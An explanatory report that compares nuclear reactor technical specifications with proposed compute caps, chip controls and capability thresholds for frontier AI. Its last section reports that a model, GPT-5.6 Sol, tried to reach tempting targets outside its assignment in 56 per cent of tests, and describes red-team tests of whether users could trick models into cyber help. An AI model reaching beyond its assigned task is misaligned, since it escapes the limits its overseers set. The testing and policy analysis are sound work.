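# Enforceable operating limits and violation tracking for frontier AI training and deployment

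## What an operating limit is, and how a nuclear plant uses one

An operating limit is a bound, set in advance, on how an operator may run an activity, paired with a response the operator must make if it crosses the bound. The licence of each nuclear power station in the United States includes a long list of these limits. Researchers and legislators have recently proposed similar limits for training and using the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, and a few rules that partly resemble them are in force.

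A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers work through a huge body of text and other data, gradually adjusting the numbers so that the model's predictions improve. Post-training is further training that turns this general predictor into a usable system, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass a test. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question.

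Public deployment means a developer offers the model to customers or publishes its weights. Internal deployment means the developer's own staff use it to write code or do research, sometimes well before anyone outside has access. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and regulators measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP.

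### The parts of a reactor's technical specifications

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Each operating licence includes technical specifications, which contain the plant's operating limits. Their content is governed by a 1968 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*. The rule concerns the physical barriers between radioactive material and the public, which in a typical plant are the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building.

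A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as temperature or pressure, that protects one of these barriers. If the reactor passes the limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause and record what it did to prevent it from happening again. The reactor stays off until the NRC authorises a restart.

The protective setting, called a limiting safety system setting in the rule, is a value below the safety limit at which an automatic device acts. If the same variable has a safety limit, the operator must choose the setting so that the automatic action corrects the situation before the variable reaches that limit.

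An automatic device depends on its sensors, circuits and power supplies. A limiting condition for operation, or LCO, therefore sets the lowest level of working equipment, or of equipment performance, with which the plant may run. When the plant does not meet an LCO, the operator must shut it down or follow whatever remedy the specifications permit. Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the equipment works and whether the plant is inside its limits. Administrative controls cover who manages what, which procedures the staff follow, what they record, who audits them and what they report. The specifications also list design features, such as materials and geometry, that would significantly affect safety if altered.

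Each part depends on the next. The cladding and piping stay intact as long as temperature and pressure stay inside the safety limits. A device acts at the protective setting to keep them there, and the LCO requires enough of its sensors and circuits to be in service for it to act. Regular tests provide evidence that those sensors and circuits work, and the administrative controls assign someone to do the tests and record the results.

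### Coolant pressure, from the normal value to the safety limit

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to prevent bulk boiling. Too much pressure could break the vessel or the pipes, which are one of the barriers. The 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* gives model values for a common family of these reactors. Each plant replaces these values with its own. Pressures are given in psig, pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

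| Pressure (psig) | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| about 2,235 | normal value | a controller holds the pressure here |
| 2,385 | protective setting (nominal) | the reactor shuts down automatically |
| 2,396 | allowable value | the furthest the protective setting may stray upwards |
| 2,735 | safety limit | shutdown is compulsory, and restart needs the NRC's permission |

The normal pressure is the usual figure for the Westinghouse design and is not part of the model specifications. According to an NRC manual on pressure control, one controller maintains it using electric heaters, which raise the pressure, and water sprays, which lower it. The same controller sends signals to the high- and low-pressure alarms and to the logic that opens a relief valve. This equipment corrects most disturbances without legal consequences.

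If the pressure still climbs to 2,385 psig, the automatic shutdown, or trip, begins. Four separate channels measure the pressure, and usually two of them must agree to start the trip. Breakers then open and cut the voltage to the coils that hold the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. The model specifications allow 2.2 seconds for the fall. Pressure can keep rising during the delay, and the instruments may read slightly low, so the trip setting has to be well below the safety limit. It is 350 psi below, more than twice the distance between the normal pressure and the trip setting.

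For this one trip, staff compare the channels' readings every 12 hours, feed a test signal through each channel every 184 days, and recalibrate the channels every 18 months. They also measure response times, testing the channels in rotation. A plant may set other intervals under an approved programme for test frequency. If a test shows that a trip setting has drifted beyond its tolerance, staff must evaluate the channel before returning it to service. If they cannot restore the proper setting, they must declare the channel inoperable. The drift then counts against the LCO for the trip system, even if reactor pressure has not changed.

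Other limits are more complex. In the same model specifications, the safety limit on the temperature at the centre of the fuel is 5,080°F for fresh fuel and falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy the fuel has produced per tonne of uranium (its burnup). Some limits on the core depend on the particular load of fuel, so the operator determines them again for every reload and records them in a separate report that the specifications refer to. These numbers can therefore change with the core, although the licence fixes the obligation to meet them and the procedure for setting them.

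### Where the numbers come from, and why they bind

Under 10 CFR 50.36, the specifications must be derived from the safety analysis report, in which the applicant works out how the plant would behave in a range of faults and accidents. The applicant must also summarize the reasons, or bases, for each specification other than the administrative controls. The derivation is easiest to see in a very small reactor, such as the one in California covered by GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *Technical Specifications for the Nuclear Test Reactor Facility* (2023). Its safety limit is 190 kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of the output of a large power reactor.

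If fuel gives off heat too fast, a film of steam forms on its surface, the water no longer cools it well, and the fuel's temperature jumps. Engineers express the safety margin as the heat flux at which the film would form divided by the actual heat flux at the hottest place in the core. GE Hitachi chose 1.5 as a conservative value for this ratio and calculated that the reactor reaches it at 190 kilowatts. For its accident studies, the company assumed an automatic shutdown, or trip, at 150 kilowatts and found no fuel damage in any case. It then set the actual trip lower, at no more than 125 kilowatts. The safety limit applies to the true power and the trip setting to the power the instruments show, so part of the gap between them allows for measurement error.

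A limiting condition for operation (LCO) keeps the reactor within the conditions its safety analysis assumes. Operators may not leave more than 0.76 dollars of spare reactivity in the core. One dollar is the amount at which the neutrons that fission releases immediately are enough to make the chain reaction grow, too fast for ordinary control. The analysis shows that within the 0.76 dollar limit, the fuel survives even if every safety rod fails to drop, although power might briefly reach 4,000 kilowatts. Above the limit, the analysis no longer applies, so the operator must shut down the reactor immediately.

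GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy also states that, given this restriction, nothing could damage the fuel and a safety limit "should not be required"; the company chose one because the regulations demand it. The number is therefore partly a convention, even for a machine that its owners understand very well. The derivation adds a written chain of assumptions, which a regulator can check and which shows what else must change if somebody wants to move the limit.

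The NRC notes in its model specifications that binding requirements exist only in statutes, regulations, licences and orders, not in guidance documents in the same series. The figure of 2,735 psig, or a plant's own equivalent, therefore binds an operator only once it is in the plant's licence. For the AP1000, a later Westinghouse design, the NRC (2014) put the corresponding limit at 2,733.5 psig. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act makes technical specifications part of every operating licence, and the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1995) that an operator cannot change them without the agency's prior approval. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the NRC changed unit 2's specifications by amending the licence. The same amendment authorises steady power of up to 4,016 megawatts of heat.

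### Which equipment needs a limiting condition

A plant has many thousands of components, and for some 25 years the rule contained no test for deciding which of them needed an LCO. According to the Federal Register notice, from 1969 onwards the specifications grew to include nearly all the NRC's requirements for operation, and applications to amend licences rose several-fold. The NRC concluded that this volume had distracted its staff and the operators from the most important requirements, with an "unquantifiable" harmful effect on safety. This was the regulator's judgement, as it offered no measurement, but industry and NRC study groups had each concluded in 1985 that the specifications should be cut back.

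An attempt in 1982 to divide the specifications into two classes, only one of them part of the licence, stalled partly because nobody could define the dividing line. The NRC published three criteria in 1987, added a fourth in 1993 and wrote all four into 10 CFR 50.36 in 1995. An item needs an LCO if it meets any one of them:

1. It is an installed instrument that detects a significant abnormal weakening of the reactor coolant boundary and shows it in the control room.
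2. It is a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as a starting condition, where the accident would break or threaten a barrier against the release of fission products.
3. It is equipment on the primary success path, meaning the equipment that the accident analysis counts on to bring such an accident under control.
4. It is equipment that operating experience, or a probabilistic risk assessment, has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

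A leak detector on the coolant system fits the first criterion. The test reactor's ceiling of 0.76 dollars fits the second, since the whole accident study starts from that value, and emergency cooling pumps fit the third. The fourth covers equipment that the original accident analysis did not single out but that was later shown to be important, either by failures in service or by a calculation of the likelihood of many combined failures.

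Operators could use the criteria to move everything else out of the licence and into documents that they control. The NRC left safety limits out of this exercise because they are more directly connected with the barriers. For plants under the newer Part 53, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* section sets a simpler rule, under which each component formally classified as safety-related gets an LCO and a surveillance requirement. That section also calls for limits on the inventory of radioactive material that could cause a release above the safety criteria, so the limits cover how much hazardous material is present as well as how the plant runs.

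### Outside a limit but within the rules

Equipment breaks, and technicians take it out of service to repair or test it. If this always counted as a breach, operators would either be in breach continually or shut down over minor problems, and unnecessary shutdowns themselves strain a plant. Under the model specifications, an operator that discovers the plant does not meet an LCO is therefore not in breach if it carries out the required action within the completion time.

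If one of the four pressure channels fails, the plant is outside the LCO for its trip system, which is an exceedance. The crew normally has 72 hours to put the failed channel into its tripped state. That channel then counts as one of the two votes needed for shutdown, so a high reading on any one of the other three will shut down the reactor. The reactor may keep running, and the operator has broken no rule. If the crew misses the 72-hour deadline, a further action requires the reactor to stop within six hours. A violation occurs if the operator keeps the reactor running after those six hours.

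If a test fails, the plant does not meet the LCO. In principle the same is true if a test is overdue, because equipment is not assumed to work when nobody has checked it. But an operator who discovers a missed test may have 24 hours, or the normal test interval if that is longer, to carry it out, provided there is good reason to expect the equipment to pass.

Crossing a safety limit, unlike exceeding an LCO, is itself called a "violation" in the model specifications, and no remedy allows a reactor at power to keep running. Anyone who counts breaches therefore has to know which kind of limit the operator crossed. A plant with many LCO exceedances and no violations may have ageing equipment and a careful crew, and may not have broken the law.

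### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI policy use "threshold" for a trigger, a cap and a target, and the difference decides whether anyone has to stop.

A trigger is a value above which duties begin. In one worked example in the Westinghouse specifications, operators may lawfully run the reactor above 25 per cent of its rated power, but each time they raise it to that level they must verify a flow within 12 hours. The European Union's AI Act sets a trigger at 10^25 FLOP of training computation. A developer may continue training a general-purpose model above that value, but the law then presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra obligations.

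A cap is an amount the operator may not exceed, such as the 4,016 megawatts at Peach Bottom. A compute cap would forbid a training run above some number of FLOP, even if the developer offered to report it. A target is a value to aim for, such as the normal coolant pressure, and a small miss has no legal consequence. A developer's stated goal of blocking a certain share of dangerous requests is a target unless a rule prescribes what happens if the developer misses it.

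A number that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another. A legislator can set a trigger low without claiming that danger begins there, because a harmless model that crosses it only creates some paperwork. Justifying a cap at the same number would require evidence that training beyond it is unsafe. Below, "compute threshold" always means a trigger and "compute cap" a prohibition. A "capability threshold" is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

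Current AI rules contain some parts of a reactor's specifications. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law of 2025 both use compute thresholds and, like administrative controls, require the developers they cover to document how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. Evaluations serve as surveillance requirements, although developers largely choose the tests and passing scores themselves. The closest equivalent to an LCO is the commitment in several companies' safety policies to run a model above a given capability threshold only with specified safeguards in place. California requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, but the developers still write those policies themselves. Neither US nor EU law caps compute, sets a safety limit that requires a developer to stop and wait for a regulator's permission, or requires an automatic cut-off that would act before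 such a limit. Neither requires a licence to train a model, which could include such limits, and nobody yet has an accident analysis for AI from which to derive their values.

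## Limits on training computation

Legislation already specifies amounts of training computation, and most proposals for a hard cap on AI development do too. A developer can estimate the computation before a training run starts, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives this as the reason governments use computation as a stand-in for capability and risk, but accepts that a rule about dangerous abilities would be more direct.

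### Counting the operations in a run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense network uses all its weights, or parameters, on every token. It does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so processing a token costs two operations per parameter. Learning from the token costs about four more, because the computer works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This gives the usual estimate

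C ≈ 6ND

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula omits some smaller terms, such as the cost of relating the tokens in a long document to one another.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. These networks contain many separate blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them, so N counts only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2×10^13 tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is 20 per cent over a cap of 10^26. The developer could comply by stopping after about 16.7 trillion tokens or by cutting the active parameters to about 830 billion. It could also add experts without changing the estimate, as long as each token still passed through the same number of parameters.

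The formula covers training on a fixed body of data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model in the example wrote and then learned from 5 trillion tokens, this stage would add 4×10^25 FLOP that a count of pre-training alone would miss, bringing the total to 1.6×10^26.

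Other computation may be counted toward a different model, or not counted at all. A developer can have one model write synthetic training data for another. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one and acquires some of its abilities using a fraction of the original computation. After training, an operator can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which is inference and adds nothing to C.

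A limit on training computation has to state which computation counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including large searches for good training settings. Developers increasingly train with less precise 8-bit numbers because chips process them faster, so the draft agreement counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

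### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | the law presumes systemic risk; the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | the developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework |
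| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | similar duties to document safety measures and report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | the developer had to report its training plans, security measures and test results to the government |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites the EU and federal figures as examples of computation used as a regulatory proxy. All four rules set thresholds that trigger obligations rather than cap training. The developer of the 1.2×10^26 FLOP model could lawfully finish its run under any of them, then train a model ten times larger. In the EU, it could argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The federal order also set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because its drafters saw a danger at a much smaller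 scale.

Belfield notes that the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise over time so that it covers only the few systems at the frontier. This makes sense for a trigger, since a fixed one would gradually cover ordinary models and smaller firms. But a cap meant to keep the most dangerous permitted model from becoming more dangerous would have to fall over time. A legislator who simply turned an existing threshold into a prohibition would be adopting a limit designed to rise.

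Belfield describes how the requirements attached to a compute trigger could tighten, from notifying the government about a planned run, to submitting a risk assessment, to obtaining approval in advance, as operators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If approval were required, a regulator could refuse a run, but the FLOP threshold would still determine only which runs needed permission.

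### Proposed caps and the reasons for their values

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.

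The post-training limit is meant for existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall them, so the draft limits how much further anyone may develop the models. For a model with 10^12 active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion more tokens, less than a thousandth of the data in the example above.

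The draft article would require runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and to use only techniques on an approved list. In the commentary on the article, the same runs need a report but no approval. The difference matters to universities and small companies, because under the article either government could block their runs.

Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, reach that amount in about a week. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes it impractical for exceeding the main cap.

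Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose a cap of 10^24 operations because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with mid-2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The cap is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study. GE Hitachi could calculate how much heat its test reactor's fuel would tolerate and derive the 190-kilowatt limit from that. The main evidence for the AI cap is that existing models of about this size seem harmless, which does not show how much margin there is.

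A party that discovers a training run above the limit must stop and report it, and the run may resume only if the treaty's technical body agrees. Nearly the same rule applies to a nuclear reactor that exceeds a safety limit.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser training cap of about 10^27 FLOP. He also proposes a cap of about 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap covers some of what a training cap misses, since an operator with more hardware can let a model reason for longer or run many copies of it. Like a reactor's power limit, it applies for as long as the system operates.

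### Limiting the chips instead of the run

More than two dozen researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also design the chips to run only models that had met a safety standard. The pause might last ten years.

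Once chips that can't support very large training runs had replaced existing ones, a regulator would have much less need to count the FLOP in each run, because companies would not have the means to do a very large one. The equivalent in a nuclear reactor's specifications would be a design feature.

Taalas, a company in Toronto, already makes an extreme form of the inference-only chip, a card called the HC1 with one model's weights permanently etched into the silicon. According to the article *Hardwired*, the model is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B, and Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips. The card also has a small amount of ordinary memory for adapters, extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour,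 so that behaviour is not completely fixed.

Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that model-specific chips have sold poorly so far because developers often replace their best models. A pause on new models would remove this drawback. They would allow some training-capable chips to remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research.

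The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging for frontier AI chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Governments could therefore halt production if necessary, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. *The Closing Window* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about new production but finds that chips already sold are considerably harder to track.

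The most difficult period would be the beginning, while the world still had a large stock of ordinary AI chips. Fithian suggests finding these chips through sales records and tax filings, and says researchers are still developing tools to check what the chips are doing. He also relies on the size of a frontier run, which an owner would struggle to pass off as other work. He estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. 100,000 chips running at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed would perform about 5×10^26 FLOP in five months, or 500 times MIRI's cap. The real chips are probably faster.

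Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday make the length of the pause depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They also warn that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists. Another difficulty is that approved models on inference-only chips could still write code and suggest better training methods. The pause would slow efficiency research, since researchers need training-capable chips to test their ideas, but would not end it.

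### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Better network designs, data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of about 3 each year, an estimate taken from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and others. Ho's team estimated that the computation needed halves every 5 to 14 months or so, which corresponds to annual factors between about 5.3 and 1.8. Some later estimates put the annual factor at around 6.

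If a capability requires C₀ FLOP of training computation today and efficiency improves by a factor a each year, it will require C₀ / a^t FLOP after t years. The table applies this to a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP now.

| Annual gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 5.6×10^25 | 3.1×10^25 | 5.3×10^24 |
| 3x | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 4.1×10^23 |
| 6x | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.3×10^22 |

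As training algorithms become more efficient, a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit far more capable models after two years than on the day it took effect. MIRI's lower cap of 10^24 FLOP would delay this but has the same weakness. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a run at MIRI's cap would match today's 10^26 FLOP run after a little over four years; at 6x a year, it would take about two and a half.

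Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into AI algorithms, which is probably the most contentious part of their plan. They argue that if only computation were limited, better algorithms would still increase capability, and the clusters inspectors need to watch would shrink by a factor of 3 each year until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Progress may also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

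The same arithmetic poses a problem for a ten-year hardwired pause. If the computation needed for a training run fell by a factor of 3 each year, after ten years it would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000, and a run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about two. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue for a decade with so little hardware for experiments, so this should not be read as a forecast.

 

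A limit on training runs also becomes harder to sustain if the stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, while installed computing capacity doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, but after two years it needs only 5.74 months. In this example, the agreement holds only while the catch-up time exceeds 6.89 months, because with less time to respond, deterring a secret run requires more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for. The catch-up time falls below that threshold at month 18.9, or at month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Halting production of training-capable chips would remove much of the growth in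 computing capacity that shortens the catch-up time.

### Fixed, falling and growth-rate limits

A regulator could lower the cap each year to offset better algorithms. A cap of 10^26 FLOP that fell by a factor of 3 annually would stand at 1.1×10^25 after two years. If algorithmic efficiency improved by 3x a year, the most capable model allowed would stay about as capable. If it improved by 6x a year, the largest permitted run would have four times as much effective compute after two years as at the start. If it improved by only 1.8x a year, the effective compute allowed would fall by a factor of nearly 3 over the same period, and the cap would prohibit models that had been acceptable.

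Reactor operators already work with limits that change, such as the fuel temperature limit that falls with burnup. They can measure burnup, but a regulator would have to infer algorithmic progress from past models, and companies keep many of their methods secret. MIRI's draft leaves the adjustment to officials. The head of the technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could make an emergency tightening lapse.

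A growth-rate limit would let the largest training run grow by no more than a set factor each year. It suits a government that wants to slow development without stopping it, and gives evaluators time to study one generation of models before the next. The limit also has to account for better algorithms. If runs may double in size each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective computation grows sixfold. To hold effective growth to a doubling, the regulator would have to shrink the largest permitted run by a third every year.

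These limits apply to single runs, so a company could stay within them while doing many runs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes limits on how a company divides its total computing capacity. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent for inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Requiring all capacity to go to customers would amount to a pause. Because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, the proposal also bars it from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

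The amount of computation allowed under a fixed share grows as the total grows. If capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the 5 per cent would equal the company's entire present capacity in a little over two years. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capability of the best models, including internal ones, and adjust the shares accordingly. This avoids guessing the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, but it makes the limit depend on tests that companies have a reason to manipulate. The group concedes that a constant share gains most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when the time is least valuable. As an alternative, it suggests restricting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research.

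### The case against computation, and for regulating companies

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws rest largely on the assumption that larger pre-training runs produce more capable models, while developers are turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer during inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to improve answers for customers or inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training programme. Under a broad definition of training, the laboratory inference could count towards a computation limit, but inference after release would not.

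A training limit also comes too late for models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, a government has to control inference, and controls on training matter less. Toh and Jain accept computation as a coarse early indicator but say it should set "a floor, not a ceiling" when a regulator classifies a model. A large run can justify caution even though a small one does not prove that a model is safe. This objection applies more strongly to a cap than to a trigger, because a cap is meant to make everything below it acceptable.

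Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount, rather than models that pass a threshold of training computation. In the United States, this would cover perhaps five to ten firms. They criticise California's SB 1047, an unsuccessful 2024 bill that covered models above 10^26 FLOP. As computation became cheaper, the bill would have covered models well behind the frontier, so its sponsors later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, so its risks do not come from any single training run. Under their proposal, the regulator could examine everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by insiders.

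This is a strong argument about whom to regulate, and it deals well with reinforcement learning, synthetic data and internal use, because a company could not move any of them outside the rules by splitting up its runs. It does not settle how much a regulated company may do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the substantive requirements open and accept that some could concern the properties of models. A spending threshold also loosens as algorithms improve. If they improve 3x a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. A small firm could then reach today's frontier without coming under the rules, unless something else covered its training run.

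Regulation can combine compute thresholds with criteria based on the developer. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A reactor licence likewise covers both the company and how it runs the plant.

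## Limits on capability, access and autonomy, and the safeguards that must be working

A regulator cannot tell from the amount of computation used to train a model what the model can do, who uses it or which tools it has. Developers' own safety policies address these matters more directly. Some of their limits specify which abilities are dangerous, who may have access, and what an agent may do and for how long. (An agent is an AI system that operates software to work through a task in many steps.) Other limits specify which safeguards must be working for training or use to continue, as a limiting condition for operation (LCO) does in a reactor.

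### If-then commitments

A capability threshold normally forms part of an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, the developer will delay training or release until safeguard Y is in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described this pattern in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies. All three companies planned tests to draw out everything a model could do, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting if their safeguards fell short.

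Crossing the capability threshold is not itself a breach, just as it is not a breach for a reactor to pass 25 per cent of its rated power. Unlike a compute cap, the threshold lets large, harmless models go ahead while holding back small, dangerous ones. But somebody has to notice the ability in time, and a model can gain abilities between tests.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. When a model reaches one, company councils review the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three developers. The margin resembles the gap between a reactor's protective setting and its safety limit, except that a reactor trips automatically, without waiting for a review.

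Developers have also applied safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The burden of proof is the same in the reactor rule on overdue tests, which bars operators from assuming that unchecked equipment works.

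### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives the definition of the framework's High level in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of the Critical level. Both definitions refer to zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and to exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the example below comes from its 2025 framework.

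| Developer and threshold | Ability that crosses it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | developing working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully helping with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants |
| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | finding and exploiting zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
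| Anthropic, CB-1 | significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | significant help in making novel ones |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

The three companies' thresholds measure different things. A tester can check much of OpenAI's definition by giving the model hardened software and seeing whether it produces a working exploit. Anthropic's thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what people could do alone, so the most direct test compares people working with and without it. DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much damage the extra attacks would do. Two companies could therefore test the same model correctly and still disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

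A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace companies' own definitions with a common hazard scale. Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is modelled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months looks short because experts have not yet agreed which abilities would lead to a loss of control.

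### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls.

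In further tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found two zero-days and used them. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built one chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

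The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model with these skills could cause harm without any malicious user. OpenAI therefore tested whether users could trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help and whether it would break the rules on its own. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the first test, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the second, staff gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

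*Path to Astra* gives no minimum for either figure. An operating limit would set a minimum refusal rate, say 90 per cent on a named test, and prescribe what must happen if a later version fell below it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and concluded that they were good enough for release, and no outside body had to agree. The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

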